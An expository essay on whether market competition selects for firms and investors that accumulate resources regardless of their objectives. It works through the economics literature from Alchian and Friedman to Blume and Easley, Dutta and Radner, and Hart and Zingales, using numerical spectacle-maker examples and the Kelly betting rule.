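# Does market competition favour firms that accumulate resources, whatever their objectives?

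## What the claim says and what selection requires

The market selection hypothesis is the claim that competition removes firms or investors whose behaviour does not maximise profit or wealth. Economists have used it since the 1950s to defend the assumption that firms maximise profit, even though many managers do not set out to do so. People now make a related claim about companies that develop AI and about AI agents, which are AI systems that act over many steps towards a goal, such as running a business or trading. The claim is that competition rewards resource accumulation, whatever the resources are ultimately for. Resource accumulation means building up capital, computing power, data or skilled staff instead of paying out or spending their value.

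Suppose two firms make the same spectacles and sell them at the same price. A family owns one and lives on the income, while a charitable foundation owns the other and uses it to pay for cataract operations. The firms have different objectives. An objective is what the people who control a firm (or an AI agent itself) ultimately want, as opposed to the means they use to get it. Competition makes the two firms behave alike up to a point, because both have to cover their costs and so have reason to buy lenses cheaply and keep the machines running. It is less obvious that both have to keep building up capital.

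In an invented example, each firm starts with £100 million of capital and earns a return of 10 per cent a year, which is £10 million in the first year. The family takes out £8 million, and the foundation spends £2 million on operations. These sums are payouts, the money that a firm hands to its owners or spends on its purpose instead of adding it to its capital. The profit that a firm keeps and reinvests is its retained earnings, here £2 million for the family's firm and £8 million for the foundation's. If both owners keep to these proportions, the family's firm grows by 2 per cent a year and the foundation's by 8 per cent. After fifty years the family's firm has about £270 million of capital and the foundation's has about £4.7 billion, or 95 per cent of the total.

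In the formal literature, a firm or investor survives if its share of total wealth does not shrink to zero, and dominates if that share tends to one. By that standard, the foundation's firm is on its way to dominance and the family's firm will not survive, although the family's firm has made a profit every year and has nearly tripled in size. The two firms were equally profitable throughout. If their payouts were swapped, the family's firm would dominate instead, so the foundation's charitable purpose did not cause the result. The example assumes that the return stays at 10 per cent however large the firm becomes, but a spectacle maker forty-seven times its original size would probably have run short of customers.

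### Usefulness, selection and rivalry

At least three arguments lead to the conclusion that firms will accumulate whatever they are for, and discussions often run them together.

The argument from usefulness is that owners with different goals each choose to accumulate capital because it serves almost any goal. This is a case of instrumental convergence, the disputed thesis that agents with very different final goals would pursue the same means, such as acquiring resources. The argument doesn't depend on competition, since a foundation with a monopoly of the spectacle trade would have the same reason to reinvest.

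Accumulating does need patience. In the example, the foundation spends less each year than the family does for about 25 years, and its larger firm pays for more operations than the family could have bought with its income only after that. Whether that is worth the wait depends on the foundation's discount factor, a number below one that measures how much a person values next year's consumption relative to this year's; a higher number means more patience. With a discount factor of 0.99, an operation 25 years from now counts for 78 per cent as much as one today, compared with 7 per cent for a discount factor of 0.9. Trustees who think mainly of people going blind now could understand compound growth and still spend the money. A foundation that never stopped reinvesting would never pay for an operation, so the usefulness of resources can justify accumulating them only up to some point.

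The argument from selection does not depend on why firms accumulate resources. Some firms retain more of their earnings than others, perhaps from habit or because the founder disliked dividends. Those firms grow and eventually make up most of the industry. This can happen without any firm changing its behaviour or understanding the process.

In the argument from rivalry, firms change their behaviour deliberately. The foundation would prefer to spend its money on operations, but the family builds a larger factory and cuts its prices, so the foundation has to build one too or lose its customers. The introduction to a special issue of *Strategy Science*, *Evolutionary Logics of Strategy and Organization*, describes a similar spiral in which competition triggers learning, the learning intensifies competition, and that triggers more learning. The organisation theorist W. P. Barnett calls this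 "Red Queen" competition. But Barnett's firms accumulate know-how rather than capital, and he found that the learning backfires when conditions change, so the parallel is suggestive at best.

The three arguments differ on what would happen if competition stopped, say because the two spectacle makers agreed to sell in different countries. A foundation that was reinvesting because capital is useful would carry on. If it was reinvesting only to keep up with the family, it could raise its payout at once. Under selection, the existing mix of firms would stay roughly the same, but the pressure that produced it would be gone. In practice, a fast-growing firm with a charitable purpose fits all three arguments equally well, so choosing between them requires knowing why its managers kept the earnings and what happened to similar firms whose managers did not keep theirs.

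### Alchian, Enke and Friedman

Alchian (1950), in *Uncertainty, Evolution, and Economic Theory*, set out the argument from selection because he thought managers could not follow the instruction to "maximise profit" under uncertainty. Each action has a range of possible outcomes, and the ranges overlap. If one project has a higher average profit but a wider spread than another, it makes no sense to ask which is the maximum. A manager can prefer one range to the other, but that preference depends on their taste for risk.

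Alchian therefore looked at outcomes rather than managers' intentions. "Realized positive profits, not maximum profits, are the mark of success and viability," he wrote. Profitable firms survive whatever reasoning or motive produced their profits, and firms that make losses disappear. The standard is also relative, since a firm has to do better than its actual competitors, and it can do that with little effort if they make even less.

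Alchian illustrated the point with thousands of travellers who leave Chicago on roads picked at random, only one of which has petrol stations. An economist who knows which road it is can predict where travellers will be found a day later, without supposing that any of them planned the journey. If the petrol stations then move to another road, the pattern of traffic changes even though no traveller has changed course. In his business example, wages rise and every employer tells a survey that he has not adjusted his workforce. Firms that already used less labour relative to capital now have lower costs than the others and are more likely to last, so the industry's average ratio of labour to capital falls anyway.

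On this view, luck can explain much of a firm's success. Alchian borrowed a calculation from the mathematician Émile Borel, in which two million Parisians pair off and toss coins once a second for eight hours a day, each pair stopping when both players have won the same number of tosses. After ten years, a little over a hundred pairs would still be playing. If the players left the game to their heirs, about a dozen pairs would still be playing after a thousand years. Lasting a century or growing very large is therefore poor evidence of a firm's skill unless one knows how many firms started out and what risks they took.

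Managers do not act at random, so Alchian added purpose back at a second stage of his argument. Because nobody can calculate the best action, firms copy whatever successful firms seem to have in common, such as a customary mark-up or accounting ratio. Some copy badly and happen to find something better. Alchian compared imitation to heredity, innovation to mutation and positive profit to natural selection. Imitation matters for the claim about accumulation because managers who see that the largest firms reinvest heavily may do the same without any view about why it works.

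None of this shows that the surviving firms maximise profit. Stephen Enke made that further claim in 1951, in a passage that *Market Competition and Selection* (Blume and Easley, 2007) quotes at length. He argued that when firms compete actively, rather than operating as isolated monopolies, only those that have almost or completely optimised their position, by luck or skill, earn the normal profit they need to survive. He concluded that economists may predict the industry's behaviour as if every firm knew how to maximise profit. Alchian, who thanked Enke in a footnote for his criticism, had already rejected this inference. He thought that equating positive with maximum profit under perfect competition relied on "a very implausible assumption" that obscured an important difference.

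Milton Friedman made the strongest version of the claim famous in 1953. He argued that the immediate cause of a firm's behaviour could be "habitual reaction, random chance, or whatnot", as quoted in *Evolutionary Logics of Strategy and Organization*. When the behaviour happens to match informed maximisation of returns, the business will "prosper and acquire resources with which to expand". When it does not, the business loses resources and can keep going only with resources from outside. Friedman concluded that natural selection helps to validate the assumption of profit maximisation. Economists have never settled whether they are following Friedman or Alchian. According to *One analogy can hide another* (2009), a history of Alchian's early work, evolutionary economists credit his article with reviving their approach, while mainstream economists value it as a defence of maximisation.

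Friedman's wording comes closest to the modern claim, because he argued that profitable behaviour spreads by bringing firms more resources. But his account leaves a gap, since outside money can keep an unprofitable firm going. A foundation, for example, can run its spectacle firm at a loss for as long as its donors keep paying.

### What selection needs

Alchian was explicit that selection requires firms to differ. A market cannot favour a way of doing business that nobody has tried, and as Blume and Easley put it, if no firm maximises profit then no profit-maximising firm can be selected. For Alchian, how common a type of firm becomes depends on the probability that somebody sets one up and the probability that it then lasts. If few founders ever choose charitable ownership, that could explain why few large companies have charitable owners, although people tend to attribute this to such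 firms not lasting.

The behaviour also has to persist. Nelson and Winter built persistence into their models in *An Evolutionary Theory of Economic Change* (1982), where a firm has certain capabilities and decision rules at any given time, and the most profitable firms tend to drive the others out of business. If the foundation's trustees revised their payout every few years, the fifty years of compounding in the spectacle example would never happen. How long a habit must last depends on how fast selection works, and some evidence suggests it works slowly. *Evolutionary Logics of Strategy and Organization* reports simulations by Carroll and Harrison (1994), calibrated to a large body of empirical work, in which competing organisations took a very long time to approach a steady state. In many runs, stronger strategies never displaced a weaker one that had established itself early.

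Growth or failure must then depend on the behaviour in question. Blume and Easley describe two ways losses could remove a firm. If the firm finances itself from retained earnings, repeated losses use them up. If it relies on outside capital, investors refuse to supply more and may withdraw what they have already put in. In either case, chance can break the link between the firm's behaviour and its growth or failure. *Evolutionary Logics of Strategy and Organization* summarises a model by Denrell, Liu and Le Mens in which a firm's performance depends on its skill and on luck that carries over from one period to the next and is occasionally extreme. Over time, very good performance increasingly reflects luck, and selection can work against the most skilled firms.

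These requirements include no particular objective, which is the strongest reason to take the phrase "whatever their objectives" seriously. Competition affects a firm through its costs, prices and payouts, and the firm's purpose matters only so far as it changes them. Evolutionary biologists say that a trait "hitchhikes" when it spreads because it happens to accompany a favoured one. Charitable purpose hitchhikes in the spectacle example, where it takes over the industry because the foundation happened to set a low payout.

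But many objectives do alter costs and payouts. If the foundation's aim were to sell spectacles to poor customers below cost, it could not do so and also retain the earnings. The claim therefore has a mild reading and a severe one, and both could be true of the same industry. The mild reading is that a firm's purpose does not put it at a disadvantage as long as spending on that purpose can be postponed, while the severe reading is that competition gradually removes purposes that require spending now.

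### Profit, survival and size

Profit, survival and growth can easily diverge, although the verbal arguments of the 1950s treat them almost as a single thing. The family's firm and the foundation's firm had the same rate of profit but ended up at very different sizes. A firm can become large and then fail if it borrowed heavily to grow. It can also survive because it is large. *Evolutionary Logics of Strategy and Organization* describes Barnett's theory of "compensatory fitness", in which big organisations have institutional advantages that make them less likely to fail, even when they are weak competitors. Small organisations lack these advantages, and those that last are formidable rivals. If Barnett is right, accumulating resources protects firms even when they perform poorly.

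Dutta and Radner (1999) separate profit from survival most sharply, in *Profit Maximization and the Market Selection Hypothesis*. They define a firm's profit as investors would, as the expected sum of the money it pays out over time, with later payments discounted. Every pound kept in the firm therefore has a cost, because the owners go without it. Dutta and Radner also assume that each addition to the firm's capital brings in less than the one before. Above some level of capital, an extra pound is worth more in the owners' hands than in the business, so a manager who maximises profit pays out everything above that level as fast as possible, and the firm stops accumulating.

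Given unlimited time, the firm is also practically certain to fail, because its capital never rises above the fixed level and a long enough run of losses will wipe it out. If the manager instead pays out at a steady rate below the firm's average earnings, the owners do worse, but the firm's capital can keep growing and it has some chance of lasting for ever. "Survival" here means only that capital never falls to zero, which is a weaker condition than keeping a share of total wealth. Blume and Easley (2002), in *Optimality and Natural Selection in Markets*, applied the stricter condition to a model without chance losses, in which owners divide their revenue each year between consumption and reinvestment. They found that selection does favour firms that maximise profit, provided their owners are as patient as those of other firms.

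## Theory: firms that grow from their own earnings

Sidney Winter turned the verbal arguments of the 1950s into formal models, first in *Economic "Natural Selection" and the Theory of the Firm* (1964) and then in *Satisficing, Selection, and the Innovating Remnant* (1971). In Blume and Easley's summary, firms pay for expansion out of retained earnings, so profit-maximising firms accumulate capital fastest and eventually dominate the market.

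Nelson and Winter reached the same result in a model where prices never change and every firm can use the same technology. Under these assumptions, one way of running a firm is always the most profitable, and the firms that use it grow faster than the others year after year. But Nelson and Winter warned that the ranking of decision rules by profit "may not be invariant with respect to market conditions". For example, if the most profitable spectacle makers produce only plastic frames, their reinvestment increases the supply of plastic frames and lowers the price. Makers of metal frames may then earn more and start to regain market share.

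In the simulations for *An Evolutionary Theory of Economic Change*, Nelson and Winter found that industries did not always become more concentrated when firms reinvested their earnings. Concentration tended to grow less when firms looked for improvements by imitating rather than innovating, and more when technology advanced quickly.

### Patience times return

In Blume and Easley's 2002 model, prices can change and each firm has a single owner. The owner uses any revenue they do not spend to buy inputs, which become products that the firm sells a year later. Owners cannot borrow or invest in one another's firms. Each firm has a rule for turning its budget into products, which may not be the most profitable rule available, and the owner takes that rule into account when deciding how much to reinvest.

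Whether an owner survives depends on the owner's discount factor, β, and the firm's marginal return on investment, R. The marginal return is the extra revenue next year from spending one more pound on inputs this year. Theorem 3.1 compares two owners using the ratio of the lower β × R to the higher one in each year. If the running product of these ratios shrinks to zero over time, the spending of the owner with the lower β × R and that owner's share of all capital also shrink to zero.

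In the proof, a sensible owner reinvests until the satisfaction lost by spending one pound less this year equals β × R times the satisfaction gained by spending one pound more next year. Comparing this condition for the two owners shows that the winner's satisfaction from an extra pound must fall towards zero relative to the loser's. But workers bring the same quantity of inputs to market every year, so total output has a ceiling, and the winner can never spend so much that an extra pound becomes worthless. The ratio can therefore fall towards zero only if the loser's satisfaction from an extra pound rises without limit, which happens when the loser has almost nothing left to spend. Spending more early on and almost nothing later is still the best plan for an owner with the loser's discount factor and firm.

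Under logarithmic utility, each doubling of spending adds the same amount of satisfaction. The arithmetic is simple because an owner always reinvests a share of revenue equal to their discount factor. Suppose firm A has a gross return of 1.10, so that £100 of inputs brings in £110 a year later, and its owner has a discount factor of 0.95. Firm B has a gross return of 1.08, and its owner has a discount factor of 0.98. Both firms start with £100 million.

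After a year, firm A has revenue of £110 million. Its owner spends £5.5 million and reinvests £104.5 million. Firm B has revenue of £108 million, of which its owner spends £2.16 million and reinvests £105.84 million. A's capital therefore grows by 4.5 per cent a year and B's by 5.84 per cent. After 100 years, B holds about 78 per cent of their combined capital, despite being less profitable. B's owner spends less each year than A's owner for about the first 73 years.

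Firm B would still outgrow firm A with any return above about 6.6 per cent. Its owner could therefore accept a return up to 3.4 percentage points below A's to pursue a purpose that made the business less profitable. Blume and Easley note that a high discount factor can make up for an inferior way of running a firm, so selection can leave an economy with firms that waste inputs but have patient owners.

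### How close this comes to "whatever their objectives"

Theorem 3.1 comes closest in this literature to proving that objectives do not matter. The condition for survival does not include the one-period utility function, which describes what an owner gets out of a year's spending, whether on yachts or cataract operations. Blume and Easley require only that more spending is always better, that each extra pound adds less satisfaction than the one before, and that the satisfaction from an extra pound grows without limit as spending approaches zero. A family and a foundation with the same discount factor and the same return would grow at the same rate if both had logarithmic utility. With other utility functions they might save differently for a while, but neither could drive the other out.

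The theorem, though, proves neutrality only between purposes that do not affect β or R. A purpose that requires money now amounts to a low β, and one that requires selling below cost means a low R, so the theorem supports the severe reading of the claim as much as the mild one.

When owners are equally patient, a profit-maximising firm drives out another firm with the same technology, provided that its return is never lower and continues to be clearly higher from time to time. If two firms both maximise profit and their returns do not drift too far apart in the long run, the firm with the less patient owner disappears.

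The lack of outside finance is a drastic assumption, as Blume and Easley acknowledge. If A's owner could sell shares, investors might bring in more capital than B's owner could save. Perfect foresight is also a strong assumption, because owners must know future prices, and therefore their own marginal returns, when they decide how much to save. For the result about profit maximisers, Blume and Easley also rule out increasing returns in firms that do not maximise profit, because a badly run firm with increasing returns could become more profitable simply by growing.

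The ceiling on output also matters, because without it the owner's tastes would again affect survival. Suppose that firms A and B earned 10 and 8 per cent for ever in an economy that grew without limit. In a standard family of utility functions, an owner's spending then grows each year by the factor (βR)^(1/σ), where σ measures how much the owner dislikes uneven spending over time and equals one for logarithmic utility. If σ were 0.5 for A's owner, the owner would reinvest more than 99 per cent of revenue, and the firm would grow by about 9.2 per cent a year and overtake B. In a fast-growing economy, a willingness to put off spending can come from the shape of the owner's preferences as well as from the discount factor.

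Firms must also compete for the same customers. If two firms with equally patient owners are each the only producer of a good that people need, neither can disappear, however badly its managers run it. As one shrinks, the price of its product rises until the firm is profitable again.

### Random earnings and the risk of failure

The 2002 model is deterministic, whereas Dutta and Radner assumed random earnings when they concluded that profit maximisers are sure to fail.

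In the simplest version of the model, a firm starts with capital y. Its annual earnings follow a bell-shaped distribution with mean m and variance s, and are independent from year to year. Positive earnings increase the firm's capital, while losses and payouts reduce it. The firm fails when its capital reaches zero. The manager cannot influence earnings and chooses only when to pay money out.

Dutta and Radner measure profit by payouts because a manager who maximised the discounted value of earnings would never pay investors anything. Payouts bring failure closer without raising earnings. Nelson and Winter had used "profit" to mean earnings, and Dutta and Radner accept that, if firms were fully rational, selection would favour those that maximise profit in that sense. Part of the disagreement about whether selection favours profit maximisers is therefore about whether profit means earnings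 or payouts.

In the simple version, capital produces nothing, but it protects the firm's future earnings against a run of losses. Each extra pound adds less protection, so the manager starts paying out at the threshold where another pound in the firm is worth no more than a pound in the owners' hands.

A firm with £20 million of capital might earn £10 million a year on average, with a variance of 100, so that its earnings typically differ from the average by about £10 million. If its owners discount future payouts at 5 per cent a year, Dutta and Radner's formula gives a threshold of about £35.6 million. Each time the firm's capital reaches that level, there is the same small chance that losses will reduce it to zero before it returns to the threshold.

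Now suppose that the manager pays out a fixed amount c each year, and that c is less than mean earnings. The probability that the firm survives for ever is

1 − exp(−2(m − c)y/s).

With a payout of £5 million a year, the firm's chance of never failing is 1 − exp(−2), or about 86 per cent. Most of the risk falls in the early years, before the firm has built up more capital. Starting with £40 million instead of £20 million would cut the risk of failure from 13.5 per cent to 1.8 per cent. A firm that paid out its full average earnings of £10 million would be certain to fail eventually, like the profit maximiser.

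Safety is expensive for the owners, as a calculation from the same model shows:

| Payout policy | Chance of surviving for ever | Present value of payouts |
|---|---|---|
| £2 million a year | 96% | £39 million |
| £5 million a year | 86% | £89 million |
| £8 million a year | 55% | £109 million |
| Everything above £35.6 million of capital | 0% | £183 million |

An owner who switches from the profit-maximising policy to a fixed payout of £5 million gives up more than half the value of the firm. In later laboratory experiments, economists gave people a similar choice between survival and profit.

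Managers in the fuller version of the model can also choose how much risk to take. When the firm is close to failure, a profit-maximising manager chooses projects as if survival were the only goal. The manager takes more risk as the firm's capital grows, and near the threshold picks the project with the highest average earnings, however risky it is.

### Why investors fund such firms

Dutta and Radner argue that some firms can attract investors while paying them less than they could, because these firms are productive enough to pay the going rate and still have something left over.

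Suppose a firm could offer investors payouts with a present value of at most £1.50 for every pound they put in, while the market rate is £1.20. The firm has to give investors only 80 per cent of the most it could pay them. Founders usually keep the other 20 per cent, but they could leave it in the firm.

Under a policy that Dutta and Radner describe, the manager works out what a profit-maximising firm would have paid out, pays investors 80 per cent of that at the same times, and retains the rest. When the imaginary profit-maximising firm runs out of capital, the real firm still has the money it retained. Its manager can then switch to a fixed payout below mean earnings, which gives the firm some chance of surviving for ever. By that point investors have received the full market return, and the founder has paid for the firm's survival. A founder with almost any objective can use this policy,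 provided that the objective does not require the money soon.

The policy works only if the market rate stays below what the best firms could pay. Dutta and Radner show that it does if firms differ enough in productivity that the very best cannot absorb all the available capital, or if founders can start a firm without spending money they cannot recover. But if many equally good firms compete for scarce funds, investors can demand all that the firms could pay, and only firms that maximise profit get any money. Competition for capital is therefore hardest on firms with other purposes when they are no more productive than many of their rivals.

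The conclusion still holds when new firms enter. If similar groups of firms start up every year, the number of profit maximisers levels off, because old ones fail about as fast as new ones arrive. Firms that can survive for ever keep increasing in number and eventually make up nearly all of the population.

### Where the results weaken

The profit-maximising firm in the example is certain to fail, but it lasts about 610 years on average. If one profit maximiser and one firm with a fixed payout of £5 million started up every year, it would take more than 6,000 years for profit maximisers to fall to a tenth of all firms. Profit maximisers fail sooner in industries where earnings are riskier or owners are more impatient. Owners who discounted at 10 per cent would hold a smaller cushion, and their firm would last about 136 years on average. If earnings typically differed from the average by £20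 million instead of £10 million, the expected life at a 5 per cent discount rate would be about 81 years.

Blume and Easley's selection by patience is also slow. Firm B needs about 360 years to reach 99 per cent of the two firms' combined capital, because its growth factor is only 1.3 per cent higher than firm A's. If it were 10 per cent higher, B would need 48 years. Owners would have to keep the same habits, and the firms the same relative returns, throughout. Over the life of a typical company, this kind of selection matters only where growth rates differ widely.

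Dutta and Radner's results also depend on decreasing returns. They assume that an extra pound of capital raises a firm's expected annual earnings by less than the interest on that pound. Without a limit of this kind, the most profit a firm could make would be either infinite or zero, and the threshold would disappear. A firm that can still earn well above the interest rate on new investment has no reason to start paying out, even if its owners care only about payouts. At that stage, an outsider could not tell a manager who maximises profit from one who simply wants the firm to grow, because both would reinvest everything.

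Cheap refinancing is a stronger objection to the prediction that profit maximisers disappear. When the firm in the example runs out of capital, it can still expect to earn £10 million a year. Investors who put in £20 million would get payouts worth £183 million, so they should rescue the firm unless fees and other losses from the rescue came to more than about £160 million. Dutta and Radner reply that refinancing may cost more each time, until investors prefer to sell the firm for scrap. They add that investors may be unable to tell bad luck from bad management, so they may remove any manager who loses too much money. Both replies are reasonable, but they mean that profit maximisers fail because outside finance is costly or investors are poorly informed, rather than because competition drives out firms with high payouts.

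Takeovers threaten firms that hoard capital. After 20 years of paying out £5 million a year, the cautious firm would have about £120 million of capital on average if it had not failed. It would be worth about £284 million to a buyer who took out £84 million at once and ran the rest for profit. Under the existing policy, its payouts are worth only about £100 million. Dutta and Radner think that high takeover costs, including the loss of the current managers' knowledge, could protect such firms, and that moderate costs would limit hoarding without ending it. A founder who holds all the votes can also refuse to sell. Without such protection, a firm that accumulates capital is much less secure than the formula suggests.

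Dutta and Radner also count firms rather than measuring their wealth. They mention an earlier model of competition for customers (Dutta and Sundaram, 1992) in which managers who aim for survival come to make up most of the population, but the few remaining profit maximisers hold most of the wealth. The most common type of firm therefore may not be the type that controls most of the resources.

Luo (2009), in *Natural Selection, Irrationality and Monopolistic Competition*, reached a conclusion closer to Friedman's with a model in which firms make no deliberate choices. One firm enters the industry each period, whether or not entry is profitable. It picks its output at random, never changes it, and leaves when its accumulated profits turn negative. Luo proves that, if each firm is tiny compared with the market and entry is cheap enough, the survivors in the long run are almost certain to be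 firms that happen to produce the profit-maximising output and have the best technology and the most favourable demand.

This happens because new entrants push prices down until every other firm makes a loss in every period. Past profits can delay such a firm's exit but cannot prevent it. Luo's firms pay nothing to their owners, so they face no trade-off between payouts and safety. Together with Dutta and Radner's model, this suggests that accumulated capital protects a firm well against bad luck but poorly against a permanent cost disadvantage.

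### Profit maximisers without an efficient market

The economist Tjalling Koopmans raised a different objection in 1957. If selection is the reason for believing that firms maximise profit, he argued, "we should postulate that basis itself and not the profit maximization which it implies". Economists should therefore model how firms grow and fail, instead of assuming that the process leads to profit maximisation. This matters beyond economic method because people often take a firm's survival in a competitive market as a sign that it uses resources well.

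Blume and Easley followed Koopmans's advice and concluded that he was right to worry. They gave everyone the same discount factor to rule out differences in patience, and assumed that at least one owner of each technology maximised profit. If the market settles down with every technology in use, each firm has the amount of capital it would have in an efficient market, but the market may never settle down.

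In one example, two firms make two goods that buyers want together, such as frames and lenses. The first firm makes almost only frames and the second almost only lenses. When the frame maker has too much capital, it produces too many frames, their price collapses and the firm makes a loss. It then has less to reinvest, so the next year there are too many lenses and the lens maker makes a loss. If buyers are fairly willing to swap one good for the other, these swings die out. They continue for ever if the elasticity of substitution is below about 0.4, meaning roughly that a 10 per cent change in relative prices shifts the relative quantities people buy by less than 4 per cent. When the goods are even harder to substitute, the pattern becomes chaotic, and the frame maker's share of capital can vary between about 20 per cent and almost 100 per cent. Although both firms maximise profit and waste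 no inputs, together they never produce the mix that buyers want.

In a second example, Blume and Easley add two firms with inferior technology: the first two could together make more of both goods from the same inputs. When the elasticity of substitution is below about 0.12, the efficient firms disappear and the inferior ones take over the market. This is probably because the inferior firms make a more even mix of the two goods, so their revenue swings less when prices change. Swings slow the growth of a firm that relies on its own earnings. A firm that loses half its capital one year and gains 50 per cent the next has lost a quarter overall.

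In simulations of a market that contains only the two inferior firms, an entrant with one of the efficient technologies loses its capital even if it starts with a third of the total capital. Here, selection favours the firms whose capital compounds most steadily, which are the ones that waste inputs. If the two efficient firms merged, a single owner could divide capital sensibly between frames and lenses, and the merged firm would drive the inferior ones out.

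Investors could do the same job if they could move money freely between firms and foresee prices, because they would never fund a firm that was about to make a loss. The cycles would then disappear. But inferior firms would never receive money, so there would be none for selection to eliminate. If some investors forecast badly, inferior firms can get funding, and how long they last depends on how long those investors keep their wealth.

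## Theory: capital markets and the survival of investors

Owners who cannot borrow or lend have to choose between spending more this year and growing their firm. A capital market can remove that trade-off. The economist Irving Fisher showed in the early twentieth century that if everyone can borrow and lend freely at one interest rate, patient and impatient owners will agree that the firm should maximise its market value. Economists call this Fisher's separation result, because it separates decisions about investment from decisions about spending.

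Suppose a spectacle maker can buy a machine for £100 that brings in £120 after one year, and the interest rate is 10 per cent. The £120 is worth £109.09 today, because £109.09 lent at 10 per cent becomes £120. Buying the machine therefore makes the owners £9.09 richer today, whoever they are. A family that wants income now can borrow £109.09 against next year's revenue, pay for the machine and spend the remaining £9.09. A foundation that prefers to wait can have £10 more for cataract operations next year than if it had lent the £100.

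This argument supports maximising value but not hoarding. If the machine brought in only £105, that revenue would be worth £95.45 today, and the owners would lose £4.55 by buying the machine. Even a very patient foundation would rather receive the £100 as a payout, lend it, and have £110 next year. Once a firm has no projects left that beat the market rate, its owners do better to accumulate wealth outside the firm.

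Capital markets also change the earlier comparison between firms A and B, in which the less profitable firm B outgrew firm A because B's owner was more patient. If B's owner could buy shares in firm A, they would invest there instead and gradually acquire most of the shares. Patience would still affect which owners become rich, but it would no longer keep the less profitable firm growing.

### When shareholders disagree

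The family and the foundation can disagree if borrowing costs more than lending earns. If the family could borrow only at 25 per cent, it could raise just £96 today against the machine's £120, so it would prefer a payout of £100. The foundation, which can lend at only 10 per cent, would still want the machine.

Hart and Zingales (2017), in *Companies Should Maximize Shareholder Welfare Not Market Value*, describe further exceptions. Shareholders agree that a firm should maximise its market value only if markets are complete, meaning that investors can trade every future risk in advance, and the firm is too small to influence prices. When some risks can't be traded, shareholders care about which risks they hold as well as what their shares are worth. A shareholder who works in the spectacle trade might prefer a less valuable project that pays off when the trade is doing badly. If the firm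 has market power, shareholders may also disagree about its prices. For example, a General Motors shareholder who is about to buy a car may want the company to charge less than the most profitable price.

Shareholders may also care about harm the firm does to other people. Milton Friedman argued in 1970 that companies should make money and leave individuals to spend it on good causes. Hart and Zingales accept this for charitable donations, which shareholders can make themselves, but not when profit and harm are inseparable, as with Walmart's sale of high-capacity gun magazines. Shareholders who worry about mass shootings could give their dividends to gun-control campaigns, but stopping the sales might achieve more at less cost.

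Suppose a company can make $100 million without polluting, or $150 million while causing $60 million of damage to others. On Hart and Zingales's assumptions, a shareholder votes for the clean option if they would give up more than about 83 cents of their own money to prevent a dollar of damage. Even if most shareholders would vote that way, a takeover can still lead the company to pollute. A buyer who cares only about money offers $120 million for the clean company and announces that anyone who refuses will later have to sell at a price that values the company at $110 million. Each small shareholder's decision hardly affects the outcome, so each does better by selling whether or not the bid succeeds. The buyer then switches to the polluting option and gains $30 million.

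A buyer who wanted to clean up the polluting company would have to pay $150 million for it, and it would be worth only $100 million afterwards. Hart and Zingales call the resulting tendency "amoral drift". They think it has weakened in the United States, because court decisions have made such two-price offers difficult, and common takeover defences effectively force a shareholder vote. Shareholders have also become more active. Hart and Zingales (2022) note in *The New Corporate Governance* that some now press companies to take environmental or social measures that may reduce market value.

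Hart and Zingales also question whether competition drives out good behaviour. Suppose a harmful technology costs £6 a unit, a clean one costs £8, and the market price is £10. Choosing the clean technology costs shareholders £2 of profit a unit. If competition pushes the price down to £7, the clean technology would make a loss, so shareholders who reject the harmful one have to close the firm. They then give up only £1 of profit a unit. Shareholders can still act on their principles in this example, but their firm does not survive if they do.

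### The growth-optimal rule

A firm's market value depends on what investors will pay for it, and therefore on which investors keep their money. Those may not be the investors with the highest expected returns.

If an investor can repeat indefinitely an even-money bet that wins 60 per cent of the time, staking 20 per cent of wealth each round gives an expected return of 4 per cent per round, and staking 60 per cent gives 12 per cent. After 100 rounds with the typical 60 wins and 40 losses, an investor who started with £1,000 has about £7,500 at the lower stake and 21p at the higher one. Yet before the first round, expected final wealth at the higher stake is about £84 million, because a few very lucky runs would produce enormous fortunes.

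Lo, Orr and Zhang (2018), in *The Growth of Relative Wealth and the Kelly Criterion*, explain the calculation behind this. Each round multiplies wealth by some factor, and taking logarithms turns the product of these factors into a sum. Over many rounds, the average of the logarithms settles at its expected value. An investor who wants the fastest long-run growth should therefore maximise the expected logarithm of wealth, which is the growth-optimal or Kelly rule. If f is the fraction of wealth staked, the quantity to maximise in this bet is

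0.6 × log(1 + f) + 0.4 × log(1 − f).

Wealth grows fastest when f = 0.2, at about 2 per cent a round. It shrinks in the long run if the stake is above roughly 39 per cent, and at 60 per cent it shrinks by about 8 per cent a round.

This helps to settle an argument about "noise traders", who trade on uninformative signals. Some economists showed around 1990 that such traders can earn higher expected returns than rational investors. Blume and Easley (2008), in *Market Selection and Asset Pricing*, reply that high expected returns don't indicate whether an investor will survive. For example, an investor who repeatedly stakes 60 per cent of their wealth on a favourable bet has high expected returns but will almost certainly be ruined.

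The Kelly rule concerns absolute wealth over an unlimited horizon. Lo and colleagues also considered an investor who wants to maximise their expected share of two investors' combined wealth at a fixed date. This goal can change how much risk the investor should take, even when the available bets are the same. If the rival takes slightly more risk than the Kelly rule recommends, an investor who starts with more than half the wealth should also exceed it a little, while one who starts with less than half should take less risk than it recommends. The richer investor protects their share by partly matching the rival, whereas the poorer one has more to gain from betting differently.

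In a stock market, investors' own trades change the odds by moving prices. According to the summary in Sandroni's *Do Markets Favor Agents able to Make Accurate Predictions?* (2000), Blume and Easley (1992) found that if everyone saves at the same rate, investors who maximise the expected logarithm of next period's wealth eventually own everything. If nobody follows that rule, the investors who predict best need not be the ones who prosper most. *Information Limits and Attractor Dynamics in Economies of Frontier LLM Agents* (2026) describes a similar process among AI language models trading with one another. The models' ranking by wealth matched their ranking by information in four of five runs.

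### Patience and beliefs

Blume and Easley's 1992 result implies that a rational investor who prefers less risk than the Kelly rule prescribes could lose everything to a Kelly investor, despite having correct beliefs and saving just as much. This problem disappears in complete markets with a ceiling on total output, if investors can choose how much to save. Blume and Easley (2006) showed in *If You're so Smart, why Aren't You Rich?* that survival in such markets depends only on discount factors and beliefs. Sandroni had earlier found that when investors are equally patient, those who predict accurately win.

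Blume and Easley (2006), in *The Market Organism*, set out the simplest version, in which the chances never change and investors never revise their beliefs. Each investor has a survival index:

survival index = log(discount factor) − error in beliefs.

The error is the relative entropy of the investor's beliefs, which measures how far they are from the true probabilities. It is the average, weighted by the true probabilities, of the logarithm of the ratio of each outcome's true probability to its believed one. It is zero only when the beliefs are exactly right. Any investor whose index is below the highest in the market eventually has almost nothing to spend.

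Suppose investors bet on a fair coin once a year:

| Discount factor | Believed chance of heads | Log of discount factor | Error | Survival index |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.97 | 50% | −0.030 | 0 | −0.030 |
| 0.99 | 55% | −0.010 | 0.005 | −0.015 |
| 0.99 | 65% | −0.010 | 0.047 | −0.057 |

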